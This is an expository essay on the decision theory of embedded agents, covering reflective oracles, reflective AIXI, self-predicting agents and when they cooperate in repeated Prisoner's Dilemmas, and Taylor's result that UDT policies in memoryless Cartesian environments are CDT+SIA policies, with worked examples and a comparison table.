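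Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, solve the problem in principle. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether a given program, which may itself query the oracle, will output 1 with a probability above some threshold. It avoids paradox because it may answer at random when the true probability equals the threshold. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether the program will output 1 more than half the time, then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so both answers would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which equals the threshold, so the random answer is allowed.

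The same mechanism lets agents predict each other. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If the oracle gave a high probability to the first player showing heads, the second would show tails, and the first would then do better by switching. The oracle's answers are consistent only if each player shows heads half the time, which is also the solution in ordinary game theory.

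Reflective AIXI is a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are programs with access to such an oracle. Because the agent is also a program of this kind, one reflective AIXI can have accurate beliefs about a world that contains another. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a computer can approximate them better and better but can't compute how close it is. Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. But they consider its unlimited computing power a serious limitation, because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

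However, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* classes reflective AIXI as decoupled from its environment. The world may contain other agents like it, but its own actions come from outside that world. If it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, it can learn to predict the copy, but it defects because it doesn't treat its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice. A related agent, Self-AIXI, does predict its own actions, but it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so it doesn't treat its actions as evidence about the world.

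### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google, joins the two sets of beliefs. Each hypothesis is a universe, λ, which gives probabilities for both the agent's actions and its percepts (its observations and rewards). After a history $h$, the agent updates its weights once for its action $a$ and again for the percept $e$ that follows:

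$$w(\lambda\mid h,a)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)},\qquad w(\lambda\mid h,a,e)=w(\lambda\mid h,a)\,\frac{\lambda(e\mid h,a)}{\rho(e\mid h,a)}$$

Here $w$ is the weight of a universe, and $\rho$ is the average of the universes' predictions, weighted by their current weights. Suppose two universes have equal weight, and one gives the agent a 90% chance of cooperating while the other gives it 10%. If the agent cooperates, the weights become 90% and 10%. When the agent plans, it applies the first formula to actions it is only considering, as an evidential agent would, and picks the one with the best prospects. It acts as if its choice decided which universe it lives in.

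Putting the agent into its hypotheses is not enough to change its behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the prior treats the agent's policy and the rest of the universe as independent, the agent does exactly what a decoupled agent would do. They measure the departure from independence by

$$S(\lambda,w)=\log\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)},$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy in that universe and $\nu$ is everything else. If the policy and the environment each have a prior weight of 1/4, independence would give their combination 1/16. A prior that gives it 1/8 adds one bit of similarity, using base-2 logarithms. Simplicity priors always contain some dependence of this kind, whatever programming language defines them. A universe with two copies of an agent is simpler than one with two different agents, because the program needs to describe the agent only once.

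The main theorem about learning shows that if the prior gives the true universe some weight, the agent's predictions, including those about its own behaviour, converge to the truth with probability 1. This condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its prior, so changing the prior also changes what the agent has to learn.

Meulemans and colleagues meet the condition in two ways. The first uses a reflective oracle. They prove that if the rest of the world can run on a machine with that oracle, a universe containing the agents is among the agents' own hypotheses. The second uses a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which can be queried only about $\rho$, the agent's own predictions. The inductor ignores programs that never produce an output, whereas a reflective oracle has to assign arbitrary outputs to them. But using the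 inductor requires all the agents to share one prior and limits how many times each can query it per action. They can therefore plan only a finite number of steps ahead, though that number can grow over time.

The number of planning steps has to grow for the theorems to hold in general. For any fixed number, there is a simplicity prior and a computable environment for which the agent never settles on the best plan, even though its hypotheses include the truth. This result also disproves a conjecture about Self-AIXI, which plans one step ahead.

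### When do self-predicting agents cooperate?

The paper's main example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 3 and the other gets 0. The two agents are identical but don't know it. Each initially assigns probability α to the other having the same policy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same prior. Each cares only about the current round, and both break ties the same way.

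In the first round, an agent gains by cooperating only if α is above one half. Below that, both betray. But every round in which they act alike is evidence that they are the same. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy betrays in each of the first $k$ rounds when the other player does too. After $k$ rounds of mutual betrayal, the agents start to cooperate if

$$\alpha>\frac{m_k}{1+m_k}.$$

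Suppose α is 0.2, and $m_k$ is 0.6 after one round, 0.4 after two and 0.2 after three. The thresholds are then about 0.38, 0.29 and 0.17, so the agents betray each other three times and cooperate from the fourth round on. If $m_k$ never fell below 0.3, the threshold would stay above 0.23 and they would betray each other forever. A simplicity prior favours a high α, and a theorem shows that such priors always contain some dependence, but it doesn't guarantee that α is high enough.

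The general theorem about games shows that these agents approach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best one by its own beliefs and those beliefs are nearly right about what will happen. The theorem assumes that the players repeat the game forever, see all of each other's actions and know their own payoffs. Their priors must also give weight to the true universe and leave every history possible. If all the agents share the same beliefs, their behaviour comes close to an equilibrium that reflects the real similarities between them. For decoupled agents, the corresponding theorem leads to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma this equilibrium is mutual betrayal.

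Outside such games, the guarantee is much weaker. If agents have to learn their rewards from experience, any set of deterministic policies can be a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. For example, an agent might believe that any departure from its routine would be catastrophic, and so never depart from it and never find out whether the belief is true. This resembles the agent that never takes the $10 and so never corrects its belief that the $10 is worthless.

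In the same general setting, a decoupled agent can also cooperate if it gives enough weight to a world that copies its actions. It then falsely believes that cooperating causes the other player to cooperate, whereas the self-predicting agent correctly believes that the two players are alike. But cooperation doesn't require an agent's hypotheses to include the agent itself.

The update rule also determines what a self-predicting agent does in counterfactual mugging. Once it sees heads, it gives no weight to universes in which the coin landed tails. It may learn what kind of agent it is by considering whether to pay, and so learn what Omega would have predicted. But that prediction earns it nothing in the remaining universes, and paying costs $100, so it refuses. It might still pay if its prior gave enough weight to universes in which its inputs come from Omega's simulation.

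### An updateless agent outside the world

Taylor's 2016 post, *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, derives a general result from the possibility that the agent is a simulation. A memoryless Cartesian environment is a set of states, and the agent is outside it, as AIXI is outside its environment. In each state, the agent sees an observation and takes an action, which leads to another state, until the environment reaches a final state with some utility. The agent remembers nothing, so its policy gives only the probability of each action after each observation.

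In such an environment, UDT picks the policy with the highest expected utility at the start. Taylor compares this with a causal decision theorist who makes an observation and must infer which state it is in, using the self-indication assumption (SIA). SIA weights each state by the number of times the agent expects to be in it.

Counterfactual mugging fits this framework if Omega makes its forecast by running a copy of the agent. The agent then sees "heads" in two states, the real one after the coin lands heads and the simulated one after it lands tails. Each occurs half the time, so the agent considers them equally likely. If it is real, paying reduces the final balance from 100 to 0. If it is simulated, paying causes Omega to raise the balance from 100 to 10,100. Paying yields an average balance of 5,050 and refusing yields 100, the same figures as for UDT. The agent therefore pays, even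 though it updates and considers only what its action causes.

To prove the general result, Taylor considers a small change to a policy. Suppose that after observation $o$, the agent becomes slightly more likely to take action $b$ and slightly less likely to take action $a$. For a very small change, the gain in expected utility is proportional to

$$\sum_{s\,:\,s\text{ shows }o}F_\pi(s)\,\big[Q_\pi(s,b)-Q_\pi(s,a)\big],$$

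where $F_\pi(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected utility of taking $a$ there and following $\pi$ afterwards. The causal agent compares $a$ and $b$ using the same sum. If it prefers $b$, the change would improve the policy, so the policy wasn't the best one. The best policy therefore never recommends an action that the causal agent would reject.

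The reverse is not true. An agent can get stuck on a worse policy, as when it asks for $10 in the coin game. Suppose a driver passes two exits that look the same and can't remember whether she has already passed one. The first exit is worth 1, the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. The best policy is never to exit. But if her policy is always to exit, she concludes that she must be at the first one. If she drove on, she would follow her policy at the second exit and get 0, so she exits now and gets 1.

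A commenter on Taylor's post derived a similar result for evidential decision theory with a different rule for self-location. Another commenter replied that ruling out histories that lack the current observation was at best "useless busywork", and at worst stopped agents with different observations from coordinating. They added that the theory would be close to UDT1.0 without that step.

Taylor's result shows that an agent can get the benefits of not updating without being part of its own world-model. But the problem's designer has to mark Omega's simulation as a place where the agent acts. Suppose Omega never runs a copy of the agent and instead proves from the agent's source code what it would do. If the designer leaves out the link between the agent's policy and that proof, no state after tails depends on the policy, and both the causal agent and the updateless one will refuse to pay.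 Dai's agent can still pay, because it looks for everything that depends on its program's output, including the conclusion of Omega's proof. Taylor left open how to extend the analysis to cases like this, including those in which the agent simulates the predictor.

### Three tests

Comparing the theories shows how little the agent's place in its hypotheses has to do with whether it pays:

| Theory | Does the agent appear in its own hypotheses? | Does it need fixed channels? | Does it pay in counterfactual mugging? |
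|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No | Yes | No |
| Physicalistic evidential agent | Only as probabilities for its actions | Yes | No |
| Reflective AIXI | Other agents like it can, but its own actions come from outside | Yes | No |
| Self-predicting agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| UDT in a memoryless Cartesian environment | No | Yes | Yes, if Omega runs a copy |
| UDT1.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(For the updating agents, the last column assumes that they don't suspect they are Omega's simulation.)

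The self-predicting agent includes itself in its hypotheses and refuses to pay, while Taylor's updateless agent pays but stands outside its world. So an agent can update and still be part of its world-model. Of UDT's two ideas, only reasoning about logical consequences affects the boundary between agent and world, because it lets the agent work out where its decision matters instead of being told. Self-predicting agents can partly work this out another way, by learning which parts of the world tend to behave as they do.

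Updating also has an advantage that the table leaves out. The convergence theorems for self-predicting agents depend on updating, whereas infra-Bayesian physicalism, the most complete theory in the UDT tradition, still has no account of learning.

All the agents in the table have fixed input and output channels. Wyeth and Hutter mention a more radical model, which Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed in 2012. In its most extreme form, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment, so its inputs and outputs are not defined in advance. Wyeth and Hutter think this version seems to capture every problem of embeddedness but may assume too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.
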